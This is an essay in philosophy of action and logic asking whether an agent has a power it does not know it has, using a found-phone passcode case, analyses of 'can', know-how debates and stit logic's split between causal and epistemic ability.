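# Whether unknown or unrecognised abilities count as an agent's power

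## What does it mean to have a power without knowing it?

An agent's power is what it can bring about, whether or not it ever does. An agent may have an available action that would produce a result, but not know which action it is, not believe that it can succeed, or never have thought of it. Philosophers of action, logicians and theorists of social power disagree about whether "can" requires knowledge, and so about whether such an agent has the power to produce the result.

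Ruth finds a phone on a train. It opens with a six-digit code and erases itself after ten wrong attempts. The code is 220348, but Ruth doesn't know that. The screen works, she is physically able to type the code, and nobody is stopping her. Can she open the phone?

One answer is that of course someone can open a phone without knowing its passcode. Suppose the passcode starts with 2, 2, 0 and ends with 8. She can press those keys in order, because nothing about her hands or the phone makes that sequence harder than any other. Pressing them opens the phone, so it seems to follow that she can open it. The case is adapted from *Power* (2024), where Weatherson points out that his character Lupin could make the movement of typing in a passcode without knowing what it was.

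The other answer is that she obviously can't. If she tries to open the phone, she will almost certainly fail, because there are a million six-digit codes and she gets ten tries. A blind guesser would succeed about once in a hundred thousand times. If the owner rang and asked whether she could open it, the honest reply would be no. According to Weatherson, learning the code gives Lupin the ability to unlock the phone deliberately, so that typing 220348 is a rational action and not a lucky guess.

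Both answers may sound right because "can" has more than one reading. In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) discusses Maisy, who faces a safe and does not know the combination. He thinks "Maisy can open the safe" has two readings. On the weaker one, it is enough that she can do something that in fact opens the safe. On the stronger one, opening it by accident doesn't count. He suggests that "she can't" comes to mind more easily because the weak reading is trivial, since everyone takes for granted that Maisy can turn a dial. The weak reading is more natural when the performance itself is hard. "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds" sounds true, although Bolt cannot hit exactly that time at will. So "Ruth can't" may sound right partly because her ability to use her thumbs on a phone is not worth mentioning, which may tell us little about power. It remains open which reading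 we should use to judge what power a person has.

### Power, ability, opportunity and know-how

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "power" for all the possibilities inherent in things and agents, including the fragility of a glass. An ability is a power that relates an agent to an action. The power to speak French is therefore an ability, but the power to understand it is not, because understanding French is not typically an action. Social theorists tend to start from results. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a dialogue between a political scientist and a sociologist, gives the general sense of power as "the capacity to bring about effects". For Ruth, the action is pressing six keys and the effect is an open phone. The difficulty is that she does not know the link between them.

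Opportunity is what the surroundings contribute to being able to act. A trained tennis player at the service line, with ball and racquet, can serve here and now, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a specific ability. The same player miles from any court, with no racquet, still has a general ability to serve. The phone's owner is now in that position, because he knows the code but the phone has left on the train. Ruth has the phone but not the code. Schwarz says that Maisy lacks "plain old information", not skill or opportunity, and the same is true of Ruth. Her having every opportunity does not settle whether she can open the phone.

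Philosophers dispute how know-how, or knowledge of how to do something, relates to being able to do it. Gilbert Ryle thought they were the same. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to do a thing means knowing that some way is a way for one to do it. A retired ski instructor whose body no longer allows her to ski seems to have kept the knowledge but lost the ability. Unlike the instructor, Ruth has no physical limitation but is missing a fact.

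Having a power also differs from using it. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on the shelf, and a person can raise her arm even while it hangs at her side. Lukes, in his half of the dialogue, insists that agents can have power they never exercise, and power whose effects they do not intend. So if Ruth hands the phone in unopened, that doesn't show whether she could have opened it. If she idly taps 220348 and the phone opens, that shows only what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls simple ability, the sense in which people are able to do whatever they in fact do. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in this sense. Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability, which requires some control over the performance.

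Logicians have a pair of terms that fits the phone case neatly. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, imagine an agent who must pick one card from a face-down deck of 52. Picking the queen of diamonds is among the actions available to her, so she has the causal ability to pick it. She does not know which card it is, so she lacks the epistemic ability. In general:

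- An agent has the **causal ability** to bring something about when some action open to it would bring that about, whether or not the agent knows which.
- An agent has the **epistemic ability** when some action open to it is one that the agent knows would bring it about.

Ruth has the causal ability to open the phone but lacks the epistemic ability. She knows that one of the million codes opens it, but she does not know which. Epistemic ability requires knowing which particular action works, not just that some action does. Logics of strategy express this difference in symbols.

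On this framing, the two sides can agree on every fact about Ruth and still disagree about her power. Francis Bacon seems to take the stricter side in a line quoted in Târziu's *The Power of Knowledge* (2025): "where the cause is not known the effect cannot be produced". Taken literally, this is too strong, because Ruth might guess the code. Târziu takes a milder view, arguing that knowledge makes a person's dealings with the world more likely to succeed. He compares knowledge to a basket of apples, except that nobody can bake an apple pie without apples, while people who lack a piece of knowledge can sometimes succeed by luck. On this view, Ruth's ignorance leaves her with the same available actions but almost no chance of success.

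### Four kinds of ignorance

Ruth's ignorance is of one particular sort, and it is easy to slide from her case to others that only look like it.

An agent may know that some action they can perform would work without knowing which one. Ruth is in this position, and so is Cyril, another of Schwarz's characters, who can say any string of digits but does not know the first ten digits of pi.

**Not knowing whether any action works.** A hiker at a stream knows that to cross it she would have to take a run and jump, but she doesn't know whether she would make it. Often the only way to find out is to try. *Knowing what you can do* (2026) gives that kind of experience a large role, arguing that people get their earliest evidence about their own abilities from exploration and imitation, before they can perform the acts on purpose.

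An agent can also have an ability that she wrongly believes she lacks. In Schwarz's example, Dotty is alone in a room whose only door is unlocked. Unlike the hiker, who is in doubt, Dotty believes, perhaps for good reasons, that the door is locked, and so she may never try the handle. Her ability to leave is unrecognised, meaning that she would exercise it successfully if she tried but does not believe she has it.

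A person may not know he can do something because he has never thought of it. Suppose a traveller in a foreign hotel has a flat phone battery and a plug that doesn't fit the wall. The television has a USB socket that would charge the phone, but using it hasn't crossed his mind. This unawareness differs from uncertainty. Someone who is unsure whether the socket would work can weigh the odds and decide to investigate, but the traveller can't do either until the idea occurs to him.

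An answer that fits one of these cases may not fit the others. Dotty and Ruth both lack epistemic ability as strictly defined, because there is no action that Dotty knows would open the door and no code that Ruth knows would open the phone. Yet Schwarz finds no relevant reading on which "Dotty can open the door" is false, and such a reading is hard to find. If power simply required knowing that one's action would succeed, we should reach the same verdict about both women.

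These cases differ in how much each person would need to be told. Dotty would know what to do if she were told only that she can open the door. Ruth would need more than the news that she can open the phone, because she would still lack the six digits. The hiker is like Dotty, since being told that she can make the jump is enough. The traveller falls somewhere in between. If he were told that something in the room would charge his phone, he might start looking, but whether he found the socket would depend on the room and on him.

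These kinds of ignorance can also combine. In a variation on Schwarz's example, Dotty believes that three doors are all locked, but one is open. If she tries a locked one, an alarm sounds and the open door locks too. Learning that one door is open would no longer help her, because she still would not know which to try. Schwarz thinks she can now leave only by luck, which puts her in roughly the same position as Ruth.

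### What hangs on the answer

The political philosopher Peter Morriss gave three reasons why people need a concept of power, which Hayward and Lukes take up. For practical purposes, people want to know what they and others can do. Brian Barry's example is the CIA, which needs to know whom to bribe. For moral purposes, they want to know whom to hold responsible. And in evaluating a society, they want to know how far its citizens are free from the power of others and able to meet their own needs.

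These purposes can favour different answers even in Ruth's case. The phone's owner is worried about his data, so he cares about the one chance in a hundred thousand and the possibility that Ruth might learn the code, not about blame. Blame becomes relevant if opening the phone would prevent a tragedy. Schwarz considers a similar case, in which opening Maisy's safe would prevent a tragedy, and says we certainly wouldn't blame her for leaving it shut. This may be because she cannot open it, or because she can but her ignorance excuses her.

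The choice between those explanations matters in moral theory because many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that you have a moral obligation to do something only if you can do it (Andrić 2016). In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (2009), Howard-Snyder uses this principle against the doctrine that people ought always to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. She says she cannot beat the chess champion Karpov, although at least one of the many sequences of moves open to her would win. She argues that people likewise cannot produce the best consequences available to them, since they cannot know which of their actions would do so. In his reply, *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (2009), Erik Carlson doubts that we typically cannot produce them. Howard-Snyder's argument faces a serious difficulty if Ruth can open the phone in the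 sense that matters for obligation.

Ignorance seems a much weaker excuse for institutions. Lukes considers city officials who are not corrupt but whose positions and routine decisions could affect the housing of the poor. He counts them as powerful to the extent that they fail to address remediable problems, including "problems they may not even see as problems". This failure to see is close to unawareness, and it seems to be part of the complaint against them. If having power required noticing it, officials could avoid responsibility by not looking. The case is less clear for the people a housing policy is meant to help. A tenant may be entitled to help with her rent but never have heard of the scheme. An assessment that counts her as able to meet her needs relies on the causal view of ability, perhaps without anyone having chosen that view.

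Knowledge of ability also matters when one agent delegates a task to another. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000), a paper on a logical language for reasoning about action, treats it as common sense that we delegate a goal only to someone we believe can achieve it. That belief is easy to get wrong with a trained AI model, which may have capabilities that neither its developers nor its users know about. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what anyone could get it to do, even by stumbling on the right prompt, but a user who needs a job done now needs a prompt that somebody already knows will work.

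## Can an agent be able to do what it does not know how to do?

Ruth can press 2, 2, 0, 3, 4 and 8, and pressing those keys would open the phone. Whether it follows that she can open the phone depends on what "can" means. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several exact definitions, and the answer differs among them.

The oldest account of ability considered here, the conditional analysis, comes from David Hume, and G. E. Moore took it up in 1912. On this analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Suppose Ruth has ten guesses to unlock a phone and doesn't know that the passcode is 220348. She would press 220348 if she tried to, so she can press it. But if she tried to open the phone, all ten of her guesses would almost certainly be wrong, so on this analysis she can't open it.

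Ruth's ignorance matters here because it affects what she would do if she tried to open the phone. She and the owner are equally able to press the keys, but they would press different ones. The conditional analysis doesn't require knowledge, though. Suppose another passenger wants to mislead Ruth and makes up six digits, but happens to pick the correct code, 220348. Ruth believes him. She still doesn't know the code, because her belief is true only by accident, but she would now succeed if she tried to open the phone. On the conditional analysis, she has therefore become able to open it, which seems right.

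As it stands, though, the conditional analysis is false. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to. The analysis also wrongly rules out some abilities. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was presumably still able to sink it. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, objects that people exercise many abilities without trying to, as when a cyclist on a wet road makes the small movements that keep her from falling.

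Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, add a case of misinformation. John is in a lift with two buttons, but an electrician has crossed the wires, so the button marked "1" takes him to the basement and the one marked "B" takes him to the ground floor. If he tried to reach either floor, he would end up on the other. So on the conditional analysis he can go to neither, although he is about to press a button and arrive at one of them. Worse, the analysis also implies that he cannot avoid going to the ground floor and that he cannot avoid going to the basement.

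### Possible, but not up to her

Linguists usually start from possibility instead, following work by David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer in the 1970s. On the possibility analysis, a person can do something if and only if she does it in at least one of the possible worlds that matter in the context. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the context settles which ones matter by holding some facts fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, whose bike has been stolen. She can ride it given the stable facts about her body, but not given the theft.

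Suppose we hold fixed Ruth's thumbs, the phone and its code. In at least one of the remaining worlds she types 220348 and the phone opens, so on the possibility analysis she can open it. Holding her ignorance fixed as well doesn't change this, because she could still guess right. The analysis also can't separate "she can press 220348" from "she can open the phone", because once the code is fixed, she opens the phone in exactly the worlds in which she enters 220348 in time. If one of those worlds makes the first claim true, it also makes the second true, unless the context changes between the two sentences.

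Mandelkern and colleagues think this makes ability too easy to have. Their example is Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board. She says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. In some possible worlds she does hit it, but her claim isn't clearly true. Excluding abnormal worlds doesn't help, because Susie speaks English and so can say "The world is everything that is the case", yet a world in which a small child says that is at least as odd as one in which she hits the bullseye. Excluding them helps even less in Ruth's case, since guessing 220348 is no odder than guessing any other number.

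Anthony Kenny used an example with a pack of cards to argue that ability isn't a kind of possibility. He can pick a card that is either red or black on request. With the pack face down, though, he can't pick a red card on request, and he can't pick a black one on request. But in any possible world where he picks a red or black card, he either picks a red one or picks a black one. So if being able to do something just meant doing it in some possible world, he would have at least one of the two abilities he lacks. The logician Mark Brown answered that ability involves a whole set of possible worlds in which the agent does the thing, so one world in which the agent succeeds by luck isn't enough.

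Others keep the possibility analysis but add to it. In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio (2025) suggests that "she can" also presupposes, roughly, that some state of hers is causally sufficient for the act. Whether Ruth meets this condition depends on which state we consider. An intention to press 220348 would be enough to open the phone, but an intention to open it would not.

Lewis later sketched a different view, published only after his death. On this view, a person can do something if some basic action, such as moving a finger, would constitute doing it and no obstacle prevents her from performing that action. Ruth would open the phone by moving her thumbs in a particular order, so she can open it unless her ignorance counts as an obstacle to moving them in that order. Ignorance doesn't seem to be an obstacle in the way that a broken thumb would be.

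### Which actions are available

Mandelkern and colleagues return to analysing ability in terms of trying, but they let the action the agent tries differ from the one she is able to do. On their act conditional analysis, a person can do a thing if and only if there is some practically available action such that, if she tried that action, she would do the thing. Suppose the golfer aimed to the left of a tree and a freak gust blew the ball off course. On this analysis he was able to make the shot, because aiming to the right was available to him and he would have made the shot if he had tried that.

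The answer now depends on which actions are available. If pressing 220348 is available to Ruth, then she can open the phone, since she would succeed in pressing those keys and the phone would open. Mandelkern and colleagues test this with Lizzie, who may press only one of a hundred buttons and doesn't know which one wins a prize. In another version, she is on a plane that is losing height fast. One button turns on the autopilot and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie says "I can!" They would be right to blame her for saying so when they learned that she didn't know which button to press.

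To get this result, they restrict availability. An action typically counts as available only if the agent could reasonably choose it in order to do the thing in question or to avoid doing it, which requires knowing that it is a way to do so. Suppose button seven wins. Lizzie doesn't know that pressing it is a way to win, so it isn't available to her. "Winning the prize" is available, trivially, because she knows that winning is a way of winning. But nothing settles which button she would press if she tried to win, so "Lizzie is able to win" is neither determinately true nor determinately false. When the goal is instead to press button seven, pressing it is available, so she is able to do that. By the same rule, Ruth can press 220348, but it isn't determinately true that she can open the phone.

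There is also a more generous reading, on which the actions available to an agent depend on how a speaker describes her situation, and the description may include facts she doesn't know. If we describe Ruth's situation as one in which the code is 220348, then pressing those keys is an obvious way to open the phone, and she can open it. That action is not available to her if we include only what she knows. Two people who disagree about Ruth in ordinary conversation may just have different descriptions in mind.

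On this account, an agent can sometimes do a thing without knowing how. Knowledge makes more actions available, but an agent without it may still have an available action that would work. John, in the lift, knows trivially that avoiding the ground floor is a way of avoiding it, so that action is available to him. If he tried it, he would press "B" and arrive at the ground floor. By the letter of the definition, then, he can go there, though he has no idea how. Ruth can also open the phone once she believes the liar, because opening it is available to her and she would succeed if she tried.

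Critics object that the account leaves the most important notion unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that availability is close to ability, so a theory that relies on it is incomplete. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue that the best recent theories take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, and they suspect that no conditional theory will ever explain it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what ability consists in. It matters less in Ruth's case, because nobody doubts that she can move her thumbs. The dispute is over what being able to move them makes her able to do with the phone.

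### Succeeding often enough

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, proposes that an agent is able to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. What counts as sufficient varies with the context, and abilities come in degrees. Ruth would press 220348 nearly every time she intended to, but she would open the phone in only about one in 100,000 of the situations in which she intended to, so on this view she isn't able to open it.

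Whether Ruth can open the phone depends on the limit of ten attempts as much as on her ignorance of the code. If the phone accepted any number of wrong codes, she could start at 000000 and work upwards. At five seconds a code, she would need at most 58 days, and she would succeed every time. She would then be able to open the phone even though she did not know the code when she began.

Ignorance also causes trouble for Jaster's definition, because an agent can have firm control over an act that she knows only under another name. Klaus can play what he calls "the cool chord" whenever he likes. The chord is C minor, but he thinks "C minor" is the name for D minor, so whenever he tries to play "C minor" he plays D minor instead. Jaster replies that Klaus's intention can be understood in two ways. On the *de dicto* reading, he intends to play C minor only if "play C minor" is the content of his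 intention, and then he regularly fails. On the *de re* reading, he also intends to play C minor when he intends to play the cool chord, because that is the same act, and then he regularly succeeds.

On the generous reading, Ruth is able to open the phone. If pressing 220348 and opening the phone are the same act, then whenever she intends to press those keys she intends, *de re*, to open the phone, and she always succeeds. This verdict seems harder to accept than the one about Klaus. Klaus wants the cool chord for its sound, and he can produce that sound whenever he wants it. Ruth wants the phone open, but nothing about 220348 would lead her to press those keys.

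### Deliberate success and lucky success

The difference between Ruth and Klaus is close to Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Philosophers disagree about how much control intentional ability requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests there may be a scale rather than a sharp line.

The phone example illustrates such a scale fairly exactly. Suppose Ruth overhears the owner recalling the code aloud, one digit at a time. After three digits, a thousand codes remain, so her ten attempts give her one chance in a hundred. After four digits, her chance is one in ten. After five, only ten codes remain, and she is certain to open the phone even though she still doesn't know the code. She has all the control she needs because she knows that working through the ten will succeed.

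Donald Davidson tried to define the ability to act intentionally as a conditional. He proposed that a person can do a thing intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it rational. But if Ruth wants the phone open, the belief that would make it rational for her to press 220348 is that 220348 is the code. Davidson's conditional is true of her only because we suppose that she has the information she lacks. In the same way, when we suppose that Lehrer's man chooses a red sweet, we suppose that his aversion is gone.

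Weatherson's claim that knowing the code makes opening the phone a rational action relies on a principle about means and ends. If someone should aim at an end, and knows that an action is the only means to it and will achieve it, she should intend to do it. Ruth has no such reason to press 220348 until she learns the code. Weatherson ties this to the theory of Mandelkern and colleagues. Anyone might open the phone by hitting random numbers, but someone who can open it has a method that would work if she used it.

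Weatherson also holds that how much evidence a person needs to know something depends on what she is trying to find out and ought to be trying to find out. So two people with the same hazy memory of a code could differ in whether they know it. If power depended on knowledge, they could differ in power too, even if their physical abilities were also the same. This may be acceptable for the power to act rationally, but it would be strange for the phone's owner to rely on that difference when he worries about his data.

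Philosophers disagree about whether a single lucky success proves that someone had an ability. Kenny thinks a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and still not have the ability to hit it. J. L. Austin thought that if a golfer sinks a difficult putt, it follows in ordinary English that he was able to. They may be talking about different things, since the darts player could be able to hit the bull on that one throw and still lack the general ability.

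Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, imagines Carol, who hits the dartboard on half of her throws. He thinks it is indeterminate, before a single throw, whether she is able to hit the board. "Carol is able to hit the board" isn't clearly true, because hitting it isn't under her control. But "Carol isn't able to hit the board" isn't clearly true either, because she might well hit it. Boylan argues that "can't" entails "won't", which is why it sounds wrong to say that Carol can't hit the board but she will, or that she can't but she might.

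On this view, it should also sound wrong to say "Ruth can't open the phone, but she might." Many people would still say flatly that she can't, but they would probably also say flatly that she won't, just as people say that a lottery ticket won't win. This fits Boylan's principle, since people seem willing to ignore the same tiny chance in both cases. If Ruth then guesses right, both statements turn out to have been wrong. Mandelkern and colleagues similarly allow that, after the fact, whatever the agent did will almost always count as having been available.

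So a lucky success is good evidence against the claim that the agent couldn't have done it, but it doesn't show that she had any control. It can also change what she is able to do next. If Ruth saw what she typed, she now knows the code and can open the phone whenever she likes, whereas the hopeless darts player learns nothing comparable from his one good throw.

### Knowing how without being able

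People seem to have know-how without ability, which suggests that the two are different. Gilbert Ryle thought they were the same, and on his view Ruth can't open the phone if she doesn't know how.

Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, describes a case that Bengson, Moffett and Wright put to 190 people in 2009. Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years, and his pupils have won medals in international competitions, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Of the 190 people, 81% said that Pat knows how to do the stunts but can't do them.

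Barker doesn't think this shows that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. She asks why Pat can't do the stunts. If his skis are broken, he still has the ability and lacks only the means to use it. If he has severe arthritis, it is doubtful that he knows a way for *him* to do them. He knows how *one* could do them, and in that sense Barker herself knows how to pull an espresso on a professional machine, though she isn't competent to use one. She concludes that the kind of know-how philosophers have been arguing about does entail ability.

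Boylan thinks "knows how" has two readings. He imagines that Rachmaninov has permanently damaged the little finger of his right hand. Rachmaninov remembers perfectly how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto, but he can no longer play some of its runs. It seems true that he knows how to play it. Now suppose he has a tour in a month and has mastered some of his Preludes, but can't work out how to manage the Concerto's runs with four fingers. It seems more natural to say that he knows how to play the Preludes and not the Concerto. If he manages the runs after months of practice, we could say he has relearned how to play the Concerto, which would make no sense if he had known how all along.

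Boylan explains knowing how to do something as knowing the answer to a question about one's own abilities. When the question is how one is able to do the thing, know-how entails ability. But the question can also be how one could have been able to do it, and an injured pianist can know the answer to that without being able to play. The survey result about Pat doesn't show whether Boylan or Barker is right, because both can explain why most people say that he knows how.

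Ruth's position is roughly the reverse of the pianist's. She is physically able to type the code but doesn't know what to type. Stanley and Williamson's view that knowing how to do something is knowing a way to do it fits Ruth well, since typing 220348 is a way for her to open the phone and she doesn't know that it is. It fits less well with their own example of Hannah, who can't ride a bicycle. She watches John ride one, and he correctly tells her that this is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how. Stanley and Williamson add that a person must grasp the way practically, and not just by pointing at it.

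Ruth doesn't know how to open the phone and Hannah doesn't know how to ride a bicycle, but their ignorance has different effects on what they can do. If someone read the code out to Ruth, she could open the phone at once, because the necessary movements were already open to her. A description alone wouldn't enable Hannah to ride, because she can't yet make and correct the movements that keep a bicycle upright. An agent who lacks a skill may have no suitable action open to her, in which case she lacks even causal ability. If she lacks a piece of information instead, the right action is usually open to her, but she doesn't know which one it is. So it is fairly clear that Hannah can't ride the bicycle, but philosophers disagree about cases like Ruth's.

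### The novice and the chess champion

Chess is a game of skill, but a novice at the board is more like Ruth than like Hannah. She can make any legal move, and a strong enough player whispering in her ear could supply everything she lacks. Howard-Snyder models her argument against objective consequentialism on her own inability to beat Karpov, although some sequence of legal moves would beat him. As Andrić sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

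1. According to objective consequentialism, you ought always to produce the best consequences.
2. In some situations you cannot produce the best consequences, because you don't know which of your actions would do so.
3. You ought to do something only if you can do it.
4. So in those situations it is false that you ought to produce the best consequences, and objective consequentialism is false.

The second step needs a view about "can", and Howard-Snyder's is related to the conditional analysis. She thinks that saying someone ought to do something makes that person responsible for doing it, which makes sense only if doing it is up to them. So an agent can do something only if choosing to do it would make it very likely that they do it. She requires "very likely" rather than "certain" because the tennis champion Pete Sampras could ace most players, though not every time he chose to. In a note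 she requires only that trying would significantly raise the chance of success. Ruth meets neither condition, unless going from no chance to one in 100,000 counts as significant.

Howard-Snyder also considers an objector who insists that on the rare occasion when she does beat Karpov, she can beat him. She is willing to accept this, but says objective consequentialism would then have about a one in a billion chance of being true.

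Erik Carlson replies in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* with the example of a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. Someone who doesn't know the combination can still dial it. Carlson offers two ways to say that this person can open the safe, depending on how we count actions. If dialling the number and opening the safe are one action under two descriptions, it may be enough that he would succeed if he tried to perform it under *some* description, such as "dialling 448-961-5237". If they are two actions, it may be enough that he would succeed in doing something else if he tried, and would open the safe by doing it.

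This last condition is almost the same as the act conditional analysis that Mandelkern and colleagues later proposed, but it doesn't require the other action to be available, and so it ignores what the agent knows. It therefore implies that he can open the safe, that Ruth can open the phone, and that the novice can beat Karpov. If the availability requirement is added, it is no longer determinately true that he can open the safe.

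Howard-Snyder tried to rebut the objection in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999). According to Andrić, she grants that there is a sense of "can" in which she could have beaten Karpov, but denies that this sense matters for obligation. Andrić agrees, and uses Eric Wiland's example of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. You can't write that article, even though you can press each of the keys it would take. Andrić reasons that if you could write it, common-sense morality would require you to, and it doesn't. This isn't conclusive, because your ignorance might remove the requirement even if you are able to write the article. His better argument is that a theory of ability has to fit our ordinary judgments about who can do what, and a theory on which everyone can write that article greatly overstates what people can do.

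Wiland's own argument causes more trouble for Carlson's side. In *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005), he contends that however well you act, you almost certainly had a better option. If he is right, an objective consequentialist who adopts the generous "can" to answer Howard-Snyder has to accept that nearly everything anyone does is wrong.

Carlson has a second reply, which works even if the person at the safe can't open it. Objective consequentialism requires him to dial 448-961-5237 because doing so would produce the best consequences, but it doesn't follow that he ought to do something under the description "producing the best consequences". Mozaffar Qizilbash, in a comment on Howard-Snyder, likewise thinks she takes too lightly the defence that the doctrine covers only actions people can perform, although he has other objections to it. Howard-Snyder answers that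 without the general description, the doctrine becomes a huge list of unrelated duties, such as one person's duty to move a pawn and another's to check her email. Andrić thinks the duties are related because each is a duty on account of its consequences, and a theory can explain what makes actions right without telling anyone to aim at that.

I find that persuasive as a defence of objective consequentialism against this particular argument.

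A drawback of this view is that if opening the phone would prevent a tragedy, Ruth may have a duty to press 220348 but no duty to open the phone, and she could not use the first duty to decide what to do.

Neither side has shown that the generous "can" is a mistake. Howard-Snyder accepts that this sense exists, and her argument against it concerns what morality may demand of people. Its usefulness for other purposes varies. An editor looking for someone to write about a cure learns nothing from the fact that every applicant can press the right keys. But someone choosing the length of a passcode needs to count every code a stranger could type, including the right one.

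## How do logics of strategy separate having a winning action from knowing which it is?

Logicians write each reading of "can" as a separate formula, define exactly when the formula is true, and work out which readings imply which. They have mostly left aside the dispute over what the word means in English. To formalise these readings, philosophers have mainly used the theory of "seeing to it that" (stit), while computer scientists have mainly used alternating-time logic, which began as a way to describe computer networks and other systems whose parts act independently.

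### An action as a set of futures

Stit theory grew out of papers by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, and it represents time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree, with a single past below it and usually several possible futures above it. A history is one complete path through the tree, including the future. The central idea is that an action is the set of histories that remain possible if the agent performs it. Duijf and colleagues give the example of Ann, who empties her glass of milk and so rules out every history in which the glass stays full.

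The actions open to an agent at a moment divide up the histories that pass through that moment, so she performs exactly one action on each history. Agents also choose independently, in that one agent's choice cannot remove an option from another at the same moment.

Logicians write "agent i sees to it that φ" as [i stit]φ, where φ stands for any statement. The formula is true when φ holds on every history in the action that i performs. The symbol ◇ means "it is possible at this moment that". In 1995 John Horty and Belnap proposed defining ability as ◇[i stit]φ, which expresses causal ability because it is true when some action open to the agent guarantees φ.

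Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player lacks this ability even on the throw that hits the bull. On other histories in the same action his throw hits the wall, so he hits the bull without seeing to it that he does. Ruth has the ability, because every history on which she presses 220348 ends with the phone open. Both would need luck to succeed, but ◇[i stit]φ rules out luck in how an action turns out, which he needs, and allows luck in which action the agent chooses, which Ruth needs.

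Logicians represent knowledge by adding a relation between situations the agent cannot tell apart. A situation here is a moment together with one of the histories through it, so it includes what the agent is doing. The agent knows that φ, written Kφ, when φ is true in every situation she cannot tell apart from the actual one.

### The queen of diamonds

For the agent who must pick the queen of diamonds from 52 face-down cards, let φ be "she picks the queen of diamonds". The queen could be in any of 52 places, so 52 moments look the same to her. At each of them she has 52 actions, one for each card she could draw.

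| Formula | In words | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[i stit]φ | Some draw open to her would get the queen | True |
| K◇[i stit]φ | She knows that some draw would get the queen | True |
| ◇K[i stit]φ | Some draw is one that she would know gets the queen | False |

◇[i stit]φ is true because the queen is somewhere in the deck and the agent can draw from that place. K◇[i stit]φ is true because the same holds wherever the queen is, so she knows that some draw would work without knowing where the queen is. ◇K[i stit]φ is false because she can't know of any particular draw that it will work. If she draws the seventeenth card, she knows which position she is drawing from, but the queen is seventeenth in only one of the 52 situations that she can't tell apart. The same goes for every other card.

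K◇[i stit]φ and ◇K[i stit]φ differ only in the order of K and ◇. K means "in every situation the agent can't rule out", and ◇ means "for some action". So K◇[i stit]φ requires that some action works in each of those situations, though it may be a different action in each, while ◇K[i stit]φ requires a single action that works in all of them. The first can be true when the second is false, just as every door in a hotel can have a key that opens it without the hotel having a master key.

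The truth values also change as they should when her information changes. If a trustworthy friend tells her that the queen is on top, ◇K[i stit]φ becomes true, although the deck hasn't changed. If she starts to suspect that someone has removed the queen, K◇[i stit]φ becomes false, but ◇[i stit]φ stays true as long as the queen is still there.

### Do we need kinds of action?

Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, argued that these formulas are not enough. As Duijf and colleagues set it out, their argument uses two versions of a game in which one player puts a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and another player bets on which it is. The second player can see the coin in the first version but not in the second. She has the epistemic ability to win only if she sees the coin, so a correct formula for epistemic ability has to be true in the first version and false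 in the second.

K◇[i stit]φ fails this test because it is true in both versions. The player knows that one of the two bets would win, whether or not she can see the coin. ◇K[i stit]φ also fails, because in Horty and Pacuit's models it is false in both. They assume that an agent knows only what is already settled at the moment, whatever she then does. So even a player who sees that the coin shows heads can't tell the history on which she bets heads from the history on which she bets tails. She loses on one of those histories, so she doesn't know on either that she is winning.

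In plain stit theory, an action is a set of histories through one moment, so every action is a particular one, such as this bet on this occasion. Nothing connects betting heads when the coin shows heads with betting heads when it shows tails. Horty and Pacuit remedy this by adding types of action, which give both bets the same label. On their definition, an agent sees to it that φ in the epistemic sense, written [i kstit]φ, when the type of action she performs guarantees φ at every moment she can't tell apart from the actual one. A player who sees that the coin shows heads can guarantee a win in this sense by betting heads. A player who can't see the coin can't, because betting heads loses at one of the moments she has to consider and betting tails loses at the other.

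Duijf and colleagues think the fault lies in the models, not the formula. If agents know only what is settled, nobody ever knows anything about what she is doing. So in their version, two situations look alike to an agent only if they did before and she performs the same type of action in both. A player who sees heads and bets heads can now tell that she isn't betting tails, so ◇K[i stit]φ is true when she sees the coin and false when she doesn't. They prove that in any model that meets Horty and Pacuit's conditions, [i kstit]φ is true in exactly the situations where K[i stit]φ is true after the change, provided that φ doesn't mention knowledge.

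This is a convincing defence of the simple formula, but a less convincing proof that the theory can do without types of action, because Duijf and colleagues use action labels to decide which situations look alike. They answer that a label explains little unless somebody says why two actions should share it. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), published a year later, still describes the logical form of epistemic ability as an open question.

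The choice between the two approaches makes no difference for Ruth, since both imply that she lacks epistemic ability. Horty and Pacuit also assume that an agent always knows which types of action are available to her. This holds for Ruth, who knows which keys she can press. Duijf and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for someone who could open a window but isn't sure whether it is locked.

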